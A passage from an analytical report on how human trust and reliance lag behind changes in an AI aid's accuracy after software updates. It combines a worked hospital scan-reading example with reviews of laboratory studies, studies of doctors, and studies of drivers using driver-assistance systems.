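| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

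When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the procedure, they found essentially no reliable changes, so chance can't explain the figures. These percentages are shares of all the questions, so they aren't compatibility scores. They are probably also higher than in routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models got many questions right only some of the time. Questions a model always gets right can't improve, and they seldom get worse.

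The measured drop also depends on what counts as an error. For the last row of the table, the researchers also marked the answers with a looser rule that ignored small differences in format, and the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A program that reads the model's answers might fail on the wrong format, but a doctor would hardly notice it. An analyst who wants a human error probability should therefore count only the errors that could mislead a person.

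### What the experiments predict for c

The hospital's version 2 makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 scans, and the compatibility score lets the analyst work out how many of them are new without going back to the scans. With a₁ and a₂ as the accuracy of versions 1 and 2, the share of version 2's mistakes that are new is:

n = a₁(1 − C) / (1 − a₂)

For the hospital this is 0.9 × 0.0444 / 0.05, or 0.8. If t is the share of these new wrong flags that readers accept, and they go on accepting 30% of the others, then:

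c = 0.8t + 0.2 × 0.30

The value of t is the main unknown. If readers notice the new mistakes as easily as the old ones, t is 0.30, c stays at 0.30 and the total error rate (E) falls from 4.8% to 3.4%. If they accept the new wrong flags out of habit, as a player who had learned Marvin's old pattern would, t could be as high as 0.98, the rate at which they now follow correct flags. Then c is 0.84 and E rises to 6.1%. The update does more harm than good if t is above about 0.65. Bansal and colleagues' game suggests a high t just after the update, but readers who can see the scan should do better than the players, so t is probably between 0.30 and 0.98.

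The share of new errors matters as much as t. If only 40% of version 2's mistakes were new, as in the Qwen update on school mathematics, c would be at most about 0.57 even with t at 0.98. At that upper limit, E would be just under the old 4.8%, so the update would be roughly harmless at worst and helpful otherwise.

With a fully compatible update, all 50 mistakes would be on scans that version 1 also got wrong. Readers accepted 30 of version 1's 100 wrong flags. If they treat each scan as before, they will accept at most those 30 again, and E will be at most 4.9%. In that worst case, c doubles to 30/50, or 0.60, even though readers behave as before and accept the same number of mistakes. An analyst who saw only the rise in c might raise a false alarm.

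Wang and Yin's participants followed unchanged recommendations about as often whatever the explanations looked like, which gives some support to the assumption that readers will treat each scan as before. But the result covers only the first few cases after an update, and readers who work for months with a more accurate version may check less.

The right-advice error rate (r) may also go up. Version 2 is right on 90 scans that version 1 got wrong, and readers may have got used to overriding the flag on some of them, for instance because version 1 kept flagging old scars. If they overrode 10 of those 90 correct flags out of habit, the hospital would send out 10 more wrong reports per 1,000 scans, raising E by one percentage point. This kind of error couldn't show up in the game, because a player who distrusted Marvin chose "compute" and always got the right answer.

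## How fast people's trust follows a change in accuracy

Readers who accept version 2's new mistakes out of habit are acting on beliefs they formed with version 1. Psychologists have studied how long such beliefs last by changing the accuracy of an automatic aid partway through a laboratory task. (They usually call the aid's accuracy its "reliability".) The experiments record up to three things, which often give different answers:

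- Stated belief is a person's estimate, as a percentage, of the chance that the next recommendation will be right.
- A trust rating shows how strongly the person agrees with a statement such as "I can trust the automated system".
- Acceptance is whether the person follows the recommendation.

An analyst can calculate the error in a stated belief about the advice's accuracy by comparing it with the true accuracy, but she can't do this with a trust rating because the trust scale doesn't measure accuracy. For example, a trust rating of 70 out of 100 isn't wrong when the aid is right 60% of the time. Of belief, trust and acceptance, only acceptance enters the HEP, through the wrong-advice acceptance rate (c) and the right-advice error rate (r).

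### Faults that went away

Lee and Moray (1992) started this line of research with a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports that trust in the plant's automatic controls rose steadily while the controls were 75% to 80% efficient, fell when a fault occurred, and recovered shortly afterwards.

A temporary fault is a poor model of a software update. Lee and Moray's participants were right to return to their old level of trust once the fault ended, but if version 2 of an AI model is less accurate than version 1, the old level of trust stays wrong until the reader changes it.

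Yu and colleagues' drinking-glass experiment came closer to testing a lasting drop in accuracy, because the advice stayed worse for a while. After 30 glasses with perfect advice, participants judged three more sets of 30, in random order, in which the advice was right 90%, 80% or 70% of the time (3, 6 or 9 mistakes per set). Their trust declined steadily only during the 70% set, so they tolerated quite a lot of mistakes before their ratings fell.

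### Ships and shifting accuracy

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with larger and longer changes, and the same team published a third experiment that year. Students at the University of Western Australia classified ships on a map into six types using written rules. For each ship, participants chose a type, rated their confidence, saw an automatic recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be correct.

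The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations in each stretch of 40 ships.

| Condition | Ships 1–40 | 41–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts high, then settles | 90 | 75 | 75 | – |
| Starts low, then settles | 60 | 75 | 75 | – |
| Alternates, high first | 95 | 55 | 95 | 55 |
| Alternates, low first | 55 | 95 | 55 | 95 |
| Constant | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Large temporary drop | 90 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
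| Medium temporary drop | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Small temporary drop | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 |

Nobody warned participants about the shifts in accuracy. Those in the three temporary-drop conditions were told beforehand that the aid had been 90% accurate, which is roughly what a hospital reader would know about version 1.

On average, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved toward the true value but never fully caught up, even though participants saw the right answer after every ship. The most recent recommendation had a large effect, so a single mistake noticeably lowered the next estimate. People who had received poor advice for a while also gave lower estimates once the advice was good again.

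Participants were more likely to follow the aid the more their belief in it exceeded their confidence in their own classification. A reader who thinks the software is right on 95% of scans and that she is right on 80% has a reason to follow it. If her estimate for the software falls to 85%, she still has that reason, so her behavior could change little. Hutchinson and colleagues found that belief and acceptance diverged further after a period of poor advice. An analyst therefore couldn't convert readers' estimates of the software's accuracy directly into a value for c.

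### Three models of learning

Some of the same researchers later tested eight models of how people might learn an aid's accuracy. They fitted each model to the judgements of each of the 240 participants and compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Three of the models differ widely in how long trust takes to follow a change in accuracy.

The first is a Bayesian model in which accuracy never changes and every past case counts equally:

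belief = (p + correct cases) / (p + q + all cases)

Here p and q represent the person's starting belief, as if she had already seen p correct recommendations and q wrong ones. Suppose she has read 1,000 scans with version 1, which was right on 90% of them, and accuracy then falls to 60%. If we ignore p and q, which hardly matter after so many cases, she needs another 1,000 scans before her estimate of the accuracy falls to 75%, halfway to the new level, and 5,000 before it is within five points of the new level. Both numbers would be larger if she had used version 1 for longer.

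The second model is the delta rule, in which a person corrects her belief by a fixed share of her latest error:

new belief = old belief + α × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With an α of 0.05 and a belief of 0.90, a wrong recommendation lowers the belief to 0.90 + 0.05 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.855. A right one raises it from 0.90 to only 0.905.

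If accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, the reader's belief starts 30 points too high. On average, each new case removes 5% of the remaining gap, so after n cases the gap is 30 × 0.95ⁿ points. It falls to 14.6 points after 14 cases and just under five after 35. Unlike in the Bayesian model, the result is the same whether she had seen 100 scans or 10,000 with the old version, provided her belief had settled at 90%.

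The 0.05, the 14 and the 35 are only illustrations. In the third model, which the researchers call a two-kernel delta rule, a person keeps two beliefs, one with a slow learning rate and one with a fast rate. She reports the slow belief, or the fast one if the two differ by more than some threshold. Averaged within each condition, the fitted slow rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the fast rates from 0.11 to 0.44. The thresholds ranged from 15 to 35 points.

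For the group whose aid alternated from a high start, the average values were a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points. With these values, if someone starts with both beliefs at 90% and sees two wrong recommendations in a row, her slow belief falls to 87.3% and then 84.7%, and her fast belief falls to 58.5% and then 38.0%. After the first mistake the beliefs are 28.8 points apart, which is under the threshold, so she reports the slow one, 87%. After the second they are 46.7 points apart, so she reports the fast one, 38%. If the third recommendation is right, the fast belief rises to 59.7%, the gap shrinks to about 25 points, and she goes back to reporting the slow belief, now 85%.

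This account of learning explains how one person can overreact to a couple of mistakes and still be slow to notice a lasting change. A single learning rate could not produce both patterns. The ordinary delta rule, when fitted, underestimated the effect of the latest recommendation, and raising its learning rate worsened the fit over longer stretches.

### Which model fits, and for whom

The two-speed rule fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, another model fitted better because of one participant's unusual answers, and the two-speed rule fitted best once that person was excluded. The equal-weight Bayesian model fitted poorly in almost every condition. Of the 83% of participants who had a clear best-fitting model, the Bayesian model was best for 0% to 9%, depending on the condition.

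Participants varied a lot around these averages. Among those with a clear result, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. The 47% came from the small temporary drop, in which accuracy went from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then back. The researchers note that some of these people may not have been trying to learn, even though 20 students who seemed disengaged had already been excluded. Still, a 20-point fall lasting 40 cases is a bigger change than most software updates would cause, and almost half of these participants showed no clear sign of learning from it.

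An analyst can't easily tell in advance which readers will be slow to adjust their trust. The decision tree in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people by how their trust changes, and it is right 70% of the time.

### What the lag costs

In this hypothetical example, a reader accepts 30% of wrong flags when she believes the software is right on 90% of scans and 15% when she believes it is right on 60%, with acceptance changing linearly in between. The software's accuracy then falls from 90% to 60%. The last column of the table shows how many extra wrong reports she would make under each model in the next 1,000 scans because her belief lags, compared with a reader who adjusts at once.

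| How the reader learns | Scans to close half the gap | Scans to come within five points | Extra wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, α = 0.35 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.05 | 14 | 35 | 1.2 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.03 | 23 | 59 | 2 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.01 | 69 | 179 | 6 |
| Equal weights, after 1,000 scans | 1,000 | 5,000 | 42 |
| No learning | never | never | 60 |

With r at 0.02, a reader who adjusts at once would still make 72 wrong reports in those 1,000 scans, up from 48 before the change. For anyone who learns by a delta rule, most of the extra errors come from the worse advice, and the lag adds only a few. For someone who weighs all her experience equally, the lag adds more errors than the fall in accuracy does. The relation between belief and acceptance is invented, and the table is based on the assumption that the reader learns the right answer for every scan, though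 hospital readers don't.

The delta-rule rows are averages over many readers, and any one reader's belief will fluctuate around them. If accuracy stays at 60%, the standard deviation of her belief is about 8 points when α is 0.05 and about 23 points when α is 0.35. With the higher α she learns faster, but her belief is often far from the true accuracy.

This also limits how small a change people can notice. A belief formed with an α of 0.05 is about as precise as a plain average of 39 cases. The hospital analyst needed about 430 scans per version to detect a fall from 95% to 90%, so a reader going by her own experience has little chance of noticing it. She may do even worse than this calculation implies, because people don't always perceive changes in reliability accurately. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people's perceptions of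 changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the underlying probabilities predicted.

### A long steady period

No participant in the ship experiments saw more than 160 recommendations. A reader who has worked with version 1 for a year has seen thousands and may learn differently. The researchers who fitted the models suggest that experienced operators become surer of their estimate and stop spending effort on updating it unless something notable happens. One of the eight models, nicknamed "if it ain't broke", works this way. A person keeps her estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then changes it in one step. This model did well mostly in other researchers' studies, which gave each person thousands of cases.

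Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) give another reason to expect trust to lag longer after a period of steady accuracy. Their participants worked on a flight simulation, steering by hand and managing fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The group whose system had constant accuracy missed more of its failures than the group whose system alternated between high and low accuracy. People monitored the system well when that was their only task, so the missed failures seem to come from having other work to do.

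The experiment measured missed failures, so we can't use it to work out how many cases trust takes to adjust. It does suggest how steady accuracy could slow the adjustment, since people learn only from mistakes they notice, and those who have stopped checking notice few. If a reader with an α of 0.05 checks only one scan in five and learns only from those, closing half the gap takes 69 scans instead of 14. Version 1 may have been steady enough to lead readers to stop checking, particularly if they also had phone calls to answer and a queue of urgent scans. The 1993 result is weaker evidence about a reader who reads scans one at a time without interruptions.

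Frequent updates could, through the same mechanism, keep readers more alert than rare ones. This effect is unreliable, because readers have nothing to notice when an update hardly changes the accuracy.

### An aid that improved while trust fell

Rittenberg and colleagues at Dalhousie University studied gradual change in accuracy over a longer run. In the first experiment, 98 people judged whether an image of coloured squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the colours were split 51 to 49 and each image appeared for 1.2 seconds. An automatic aid gave its answer first. Each person did six blocks of 50 images and rated their trust in the aid after every ten images.

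For 45 people, the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, dropping ten percentage points per block. For the other 53 it did the reverse, rising from 50% to 100%. Participants got no feedback on their answers, but they were told that the aid's accuracy might vary between the imaginary places where they were testing soil.

When the aid got worse, trust stayed high for a while before falling, as one would expect. When the aid improved, trust fell steadily from the first block to the last. By the end, the aid never made a mistake, but these participants trusted it less than they had when it was guessing. Their answers still became more accurate as the aid did.

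An aid that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than guessing, so a second experiment gave 49 new people an aid that started at 70% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that developers should wait until an aid is reasonably accurate before anyone uses it, and suggest about 70% as a guide.

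The difference between the 50% and 70% groups is less clear than that advice implies. The researchers recruited the second group later instead of assigning people to groups at random. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% one. Trusting the aid more also barely improved their own accuracy, which stayed between 80% and 85%, although copying the aid would have got all of the last 150 images right.

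The 50% result is probably an extreme case for a hospital, because vendors don't sell software that performs at chance. The delay in the group whose aid got worse is more relevant, because a reader's trust could stay high for some time while the software's accuracy falls a little with each update.

### Trust stays flat while people follow the aid

Rittenberg and colleagues didn't record whether people followed the advice, so they had to infer it from accuracy. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the first experiment with 80 people and measured acceptance directly. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. When the first answer disagreed with the aid, the researchers recorded whether the person switched.

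Trust ratings didn't change significantly in either group. Switching, a measure of acceptance, rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the aid improved and fell by about 3 when it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Over the whole experiment, switching changed by 10 to 15 points, while the aid's accuracy changed by 50.

Final accuracy followed the aid more closely, which Holland and colleagues take as further evidence that people depended on it. It is weaker evidence about whether people adapted, because someone who consistently switches to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements will still give worse final answers when the aid gets worse. Measuring c requires the switching rate for wrong advice alone, but Holland and colleagues counted right and wrong advice together.

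The lack of feedback could have explained the flat ratings, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the design but showed 80 people the right answer after every image. Trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's ratings changed reliably from block to block. People's own accuracy again followed the aid's, more strongly in the group whose aid got worse. The researchers think that people who start with a good aid may decide early that it works and then watch it less critically.

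The three studies come from the same laboratory and used almost the same task and the same range of accuracy, but their results differed. In the first, trust fell in both groups. In the second, it stayed flat at about the same level in both groups, and in the third it stayed flat at different levels. With about 40 to 50 people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance. None of the studies gives a usable estimate of the trust lag, meaning the number of cases it takes for trust to adjust after accuracy changes.

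The ship experiments also gave feedback after every case, and there people's beliefs did change. One likely reason is the question people were asked. Hutchinson's group asked for the probability that the next recommendation would be right, which prompts people to think about recent cases. Agreement with "I can trust the automated system" reflects an overall attitude, which someone might reasonably keep while expecting a few more mistakes. A hospital that surveys its readers about trust after an update could get the same ratings as before, whether or not they had noticed the change.

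### Reports that don't move

People often give the same answer twice, even when asked for a probability. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with an AI system: ten on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about images. In each task, a person saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

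Of the 7,200 belief changes, 67.3% were exactly zero, and 76.4% were smaller than five points. The original analysis compared people's changes with those of a Bayesian learner and found a slope of 0.494, meaning that people changed their beliefs about half as much as the Bayesian learner would. Among the nonzero changes, the slope was 0.949. The overall slope of about one half therefore combines many reports that didn't change at all with a smaller number that changed about as much as the Bayesian learner's would.

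The second figure makes people look better at updating because it leaves out every case in which someone ignored the evidence. Biswas and colleagues present it as a description and don't claim that people's underlying reasoning is nearly Bayesian. They also warn that a person's belief may change even when their report doesn't. The person may round to the nearest ten, not bother to move a slider for a small change, or be tired of the question.

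Under the delta rule, a reader can learn from every case even though most of her reports don't change. If she believes the AI is right 90% of the time and her learning rate (α) is 0.03, a correct recommendation raises that belief by 0.3 points. When she reports it as a whole number, she will usually report 90 again.

Rounding to whole numbers can't explain all of the zeros, though. Outcomes differed from people's beliefs by about 44 points on average, so someone who moved 3% of the way toward the outcome would shift by about 1.3 points, enough to change a whole-number report. For rounding to explain every zero, people would have to be learning more slowly than that or rounding to fives and tens. Those who never changed their report in 30 tasks saw outcomes just as surprising as everyone else did. They also ended up further from the AI's real accuracy, 29.5 points away on average compared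 with 21.1 for the rest, so at least some of them probably failed to learn.

The slider's starting position also matters. In the ship experiments, the slider returned to 50 before each judgement, so participants had to set it again each time. In some earlier studies of probability learning, it stayed at the last answer, and critics argue that this encouraged people to leave it alone and then change it in occasional large steps. A hospital that wants to track its readers' beliefs should clear the previous answer before each question.

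Ten tasks of each type are too few to measure a trust lag, and the researchers say they were also too few for assigning people to learning models. When they simulated people who never updated and fitted all the models to the results, they identified the right model only 60% of the time. The study is more useful as a check on other experiments, because a researcher who counts the cases before flat reports start to change would be measuring people's reporting habits as well as the lag.

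### Gains and losses of accuracy

The delta rule predicts the same average lag whether accuracy rises or falls. With an α of 0.05, trust takes 14 cases on average to move halfway from 90% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. A mistake moves a belief of 90% nine times as far as a success does, but mistakes are also rarer when accuracy is 90%, so the two effects balance.

People don't seem to respond equally to gains and losses in accuracy. Rittenberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which failures lowered trust more than successes restored it, and their own 50% group never regained trust in an aid that had become perfect. Hutchinson's participants kept lower estimates after a period of bad advice. But Holland and Neyedli's participants, who got feedback, didn't change their ratings after either gains or losses, so a general rule that people learn fast about losses and slowly about gains is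 too simple. The evidence better supports the claim that trust recovers slowly after early or severe failures.

The timing of a failure may matter less than expected. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment on automation failures during drives, trust fell by an average of 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one, compared with the rating just before the failure. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the drops varied widely between people. If people weighed all their experience equally, a late failure should have reduced trust less, because they had more good experience to offset it.

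A lag in trust would affect the hospital's error rate differently depending on whether accuracy falls or rises. If accuracy falls, readers accept too many wrong flags, and c is too high for the new version. If it rises, they override too many right flags, and r is too high. Players in Bansal and colleagues' game similarly kept refusing advice that the update had corrected. Low trust has some benefit, since a wary reader also accepts fewer wrong flags.

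The asymmetry matters most when a vendor withdraws a bad update. Suppose version 2 makes an embarrassing run of mistakes, and the vendor restores version 1, which is right on 90% of scans. The readers are now wary, so their c has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15, and their r has risen from 0.02 to 0.04 because they override more right flags. In 1,000 scans they accept 15 wrong flags instead of 30, but make 36 errors on right flags instead of 18. They therefore produce 51 wrong reports, compared with 48 before version 2.

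With these invented numbers, the total hardly changes, but its make-up does. If r had risen to 0.06, the total would be 69. An HEP measured with version 1 before a bad update may not hold after the vendor restores version 1, even though the software is identical.

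## Whether the laboratory lag carries over to professional work

The students who classified ships learned the right answer after each one, but most professionals who use AI advice do not get feedback on every case. The laboratory lags are counts of cases with feedback, so an analyst applying them to a hospital has to know how many of its cases come with feedback.

### Cases that bring no answer

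After accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, a reader with a learning rate of 0.05 needed 35 cases for her estimate to come within five points of the new level. If only one scan in 20 brings feedback, she needs 700 scans. The hospital's nine readers share 10,000 scans a year, about 1,100 each, so this takes her about seven and a half months. A vendor that updates monthly would replace the version several times in that period. With the same invented link between belief and acceptance as before, the lag would add about 22 wrong reports to her first 1,000 scans after the fall, compared with about one if she had feedback on every scan.

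Multiplying by 20 works only if the cases with feedback are a random sample, which they seldom are. At the hospital, biopsies follow suspicious scans. In the earlier example, where 7% of scans show disease, about 110 scans in 1,000 go to biopsy, which confirms about 58% of the flags. If an update made the software catch only 70% of diseased scans instead of 90%, it would miss 21 diseased scans in every 1,000 instead of 7, but the share of flags that biopsies confirm would fall only from 58% to 51%. Detecting that fall would take about 1,000 biopsies from each version, or roughly a year's worth for the whole hospital. One reader, with about ten biopsies a month, would have too few to detect it.

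Other jobs differ in how soon workers learn whether they were right, if they learn at all. A driver sees within seconds that the car is drifting out of its lane. A plant operator usually sees how the process responds within minutes or hours, but the faults that matter most are rare, so operators get little practice with them. A nurse who gets an AI warning that a patient is about to deteriorate may call a doctor. If the patient then stays well, she can't tell whether the warning was false or the treatment worked. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a college that turns down an applicant never learns how the applicant would have done there.

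### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People form a view of a model even without feedback. Lu and Yin suspected that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure of their own answer, and tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. For each pair at a speed-dating event, the workers guessed whether one person would want to see their date again, saw a model's prediction, and gave a final answer.

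In the first experiment, 301 people did 20 tasks on which most people in a pilot study had felt confident. Everyone's model was right on 14 of the 20, but it matched the pilot group's majority answer on 8, 14 or 20 of them, depending on the condition. Participants then did ten harder tasks, on which the model made the same predictions for everyone. Nobody learned whether any answer was right. The more the model had agreed with people on the first 20 tasks, the more they followed it on the harder ones, whether it was right or wrong, and the more accurate they thought it was. People in the highest-agreement condition switched to the model's answer more often than those in the lowest, by about half a standard deviation.

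The majority had been wrong on six of the 20 tasks. The model that always agreed with the majority repeated all six mistakes, while the model that agreed least got those six right but was wrong on six others. People therefore relied most on the model that could not correct any of the majority's mistakes. If version 2 of the hospital's software started catching a kind of tumour that all nine readers tend to overlook, they might well trust it less.

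Agreement does carry some information about accuracy. If the software is right on a share a of scans, the reader alone would be right on a share s, and their mistakes are unrelated, then with two possible answers:

agreement rate = as + (1 − a)(1 − s)

When the software's accuracy changes, its rate of agreement with a reader changes by 2s − 1 times as much, where s is the reader's own accuracy. If she is right on 95% of scans, a five-point fall in the software's accuracy lowers agreement by 4.5 points, so she can see nearly all of the fall without any biopsies. If she is right on 75%, agreement falls by only 2.5 points. It falls even less if an update makes the software wrong on scans she also gets wrong, because they then agree on the wrong answer. She also has to judge each scan before looking at the software's flag, or the flag will influence her judgment.

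Lu and Yin's second experiment is more encouraging. After the first 20 tasks, they told 466 people that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those tasks. People told 80% then relied on the model more than people told 50%, though the difference was modest (0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations). Once people had this figure, the model's earlier agreement with them no longer had a reliable effect on its own.

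The third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on tasks they felt sure about lowered their reliance, but only if they also felt sure about the tasks on which they had agreed. Lu and Yin think people may use confident disagreements to check for obvious mistakes. This result is less reliable, since the researchers dropped about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable. If the finding holds for scans, readers would react more quickly to new mistakes on easy scans than on scarred ones.

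These experiments predate ChatGPT. The model gave only yes-or-no answers, with an accuracy the researchers had set in advance, and participants had no expertise in the task. Later work has done little to address these limits. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) still reported only a few studies of how people rely on AI when feedback is scarce, and cited Lu and Yin's as its example.

### When the cases change

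Under distribution shift, when cases differ from those the model learned from, the model may get worse on the same cases that people are unsure about. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) studied how people rely on a model under these conditions. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they found, surprisingly, that people relied on the model more on the unfamiliar cases, where it did worse.

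One plausible reason is that unfamiliar cases are hard for people too. In the ship experiments, the more participants trusted the aid over themselves, the more they followed it. A reader given images from a new scanner may lose confidence in her own reading faster than in the software, and c would then rise just as accuracy fell. The problem would be reliance moving in the wrong direction, rather than the trust lag, in which reliance adjusts too slowly.

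*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) seems to point the other way. It argues that most experiments favor the AI by testing it on cases drawn at random from the dataset it was trained on. The study covered predictions of reoffending and of people's professions. It suggests that people working with AI have a better chance of outperforming the AI alone on unfamiliar cases, because the AI does worse on them.

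The two findings are compatible because readers can outperform the software after a shift and still make more errors than they did before it. Suppose the software's error rate rises from 5% to 20%, and the rate for readers using it rises from 5% to 12%. The readers now make fewer errors than the software, but the hospital sends out more than twice as many wrong reports as before. Only the 12% matters for estimating the human error probability (HEP).

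People can respond sensibly when told that a case is unfamiliar. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) found that online participants relied less on a health prediction when a low score marked the data as unlike the model's training data. Without such a score, people have to notice the difference themselves.

### Domain knowledge and colleagues

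Professionals can check advice against the case itself, which is the best reason to expect them to do better than laboratory subjects. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides some evidence on how far this protects them. Doctors recruited online, 20 in each condition, each diagnosed 30 written patient cases. For each case, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the right one and rated their trust in the AI. Unaided, the doctors were right 74% of the time, compared with about 71% for the AI.

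The researchers looked at cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, doctors switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. So professional knowledge protected doctors from most wrong advice, even at high trust, but high trust still made them about three times as likely to accept it.

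These figures suggest how many errors a lag could cause. Of every 100 wrong diagnoses that a doctor would have disputed, she would accept up to 18 more if an update has made the AI worse and her trust hasn't fallen yet than if it has. After a bad update is withdrawn, if her trust hasn't recovered yet, she might reject 28 more of every 100 correct diagnoses that would have fixed her own mistake.

Srinivasan and Thomason didn't assign trust at random, so some of the difference may come from the doctors themselves. Doctors who know less may both trust the AI more and follow it more. The 26% also isn't a value for c, since it leaves out the cases where the doctor's first diagnosis was the same wrong one. And even this study, with real doctors, gave them the right answer every time. (The researchers rejected anyone who scored near chance, in case they had lied about being doctors.)

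Trust is also hard to infer from the hospital's records. The same paper tested several ways of estimating trust from people's behavior in each case, and none was accurate enough to identify the moments of high and low trust.

Colleagues could shorten the lag a great deal. If the nine readers discussed every biopsy result together, each would hear about 35 informative cases in the under four weeks it takes the hospital to read 700 scans, instead of the seven and a half months it takes her to read 700 of her own. Hearing about a colleague's case probably teaches less than having one, so the real gain would be smaller. Colleagues can also settle on a wrong account of what the software does, or on several conflicting ones, as the regular users of the Civil War photograph site did.

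### Drivers after a software update

Driving offers the closest thing to direct observation, because carmakers update driver-assistance software while researchers are studying the people who use it. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent two Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane while the driver remains responsible. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by car insurers, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

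Volvo's dealer installed two updates during the study that the researchers hadn't asked for. After the June 2017 update, a researcher on a test drive noticed that the steering stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as curves and exits without lane lines. The July 2018 update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. The researchers sorted the drivers into three groups by the software they had used, and coded what each driver was doing from video. The table gives the share of time on limited-access roads above 25 mph, including time without automation.

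| Group | Software | Drivers | Hands busy with a phone, controls, food or other objects | Of which holding a phone | Both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before both updates | 10 | 13.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| B | After the first update | 10 | 11.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| C | After both updates | 9 | 22.6% | 9.0% | 0.7% |

With Pilot Assist on, drivers in groups A and B were more distracted in the last two weeks than in the first two. Group C was highly distracted from the start.

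The groups differed in too many other ways to conclude that the second update made drivers careless. The training for groups A and B stressed the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The researchers also changed the recruitment rule for group C, from commuting five days a week to driving at least 100 highway miles a week. The groups varied widely in how much they drove and used automation. Holding a phone accounts for most of the gap between groups C and A, and with nine people, one or two habitual phone-holders could produce it.

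The design also can't show a lag in unlearning old habits, because no driver in the analysis switched versions. The researchers measured distraction, which makes errors more likely but isn't an error rate.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study of Tesla's Autopilot, covered even more updates. It followed 14 drivers new to such systems for a month each, and the cars ran 12 software versions over the course of the study. The researchers listed all the versions but left their effect on drivers outside the study's scope. This is understandable, since splitting 14 drivers across 12 versions would leave very few for any one comparison.

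They did find that drivers learned the system's alert pattern precisely. Over the month, drivers responded faster to reminders to hold the wheel and triggered fewer of the later, more intense alerts, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the longer drivers used the system, the sooner they took their hands off again after an alert. An update that changed the timing of reminders would make this knowledge out of date, but the driver would find out at the next alert. If the new version handled a particular bend worse, she would not find out until she drove it.

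A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up this kind of gradual change. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. If an update arrived in the third week, a researcher comparing the two halves of the month could mistake a drift already under way for an effect of the update.

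Release notes, which laboratory subjects usually lack, could in principle shorten the lag, depending on what they contain. Volvo's dealer gave the researchers a record that an update had taken place, with little on what it changed. Company representatives explained the purpose in November 2023, more than six years after the first update. Tesla gives its owners more detail. The December 2023 notes that Electrek (2023) reproduced include a new way to switch Autopilot on, stricter attention checks near traffic lights, and a one-week suspension for repeated misuse. The notes describe what the car now requires of a driver but not where the steering is more or less likely to fail, which she would need to know to adjust her trust.

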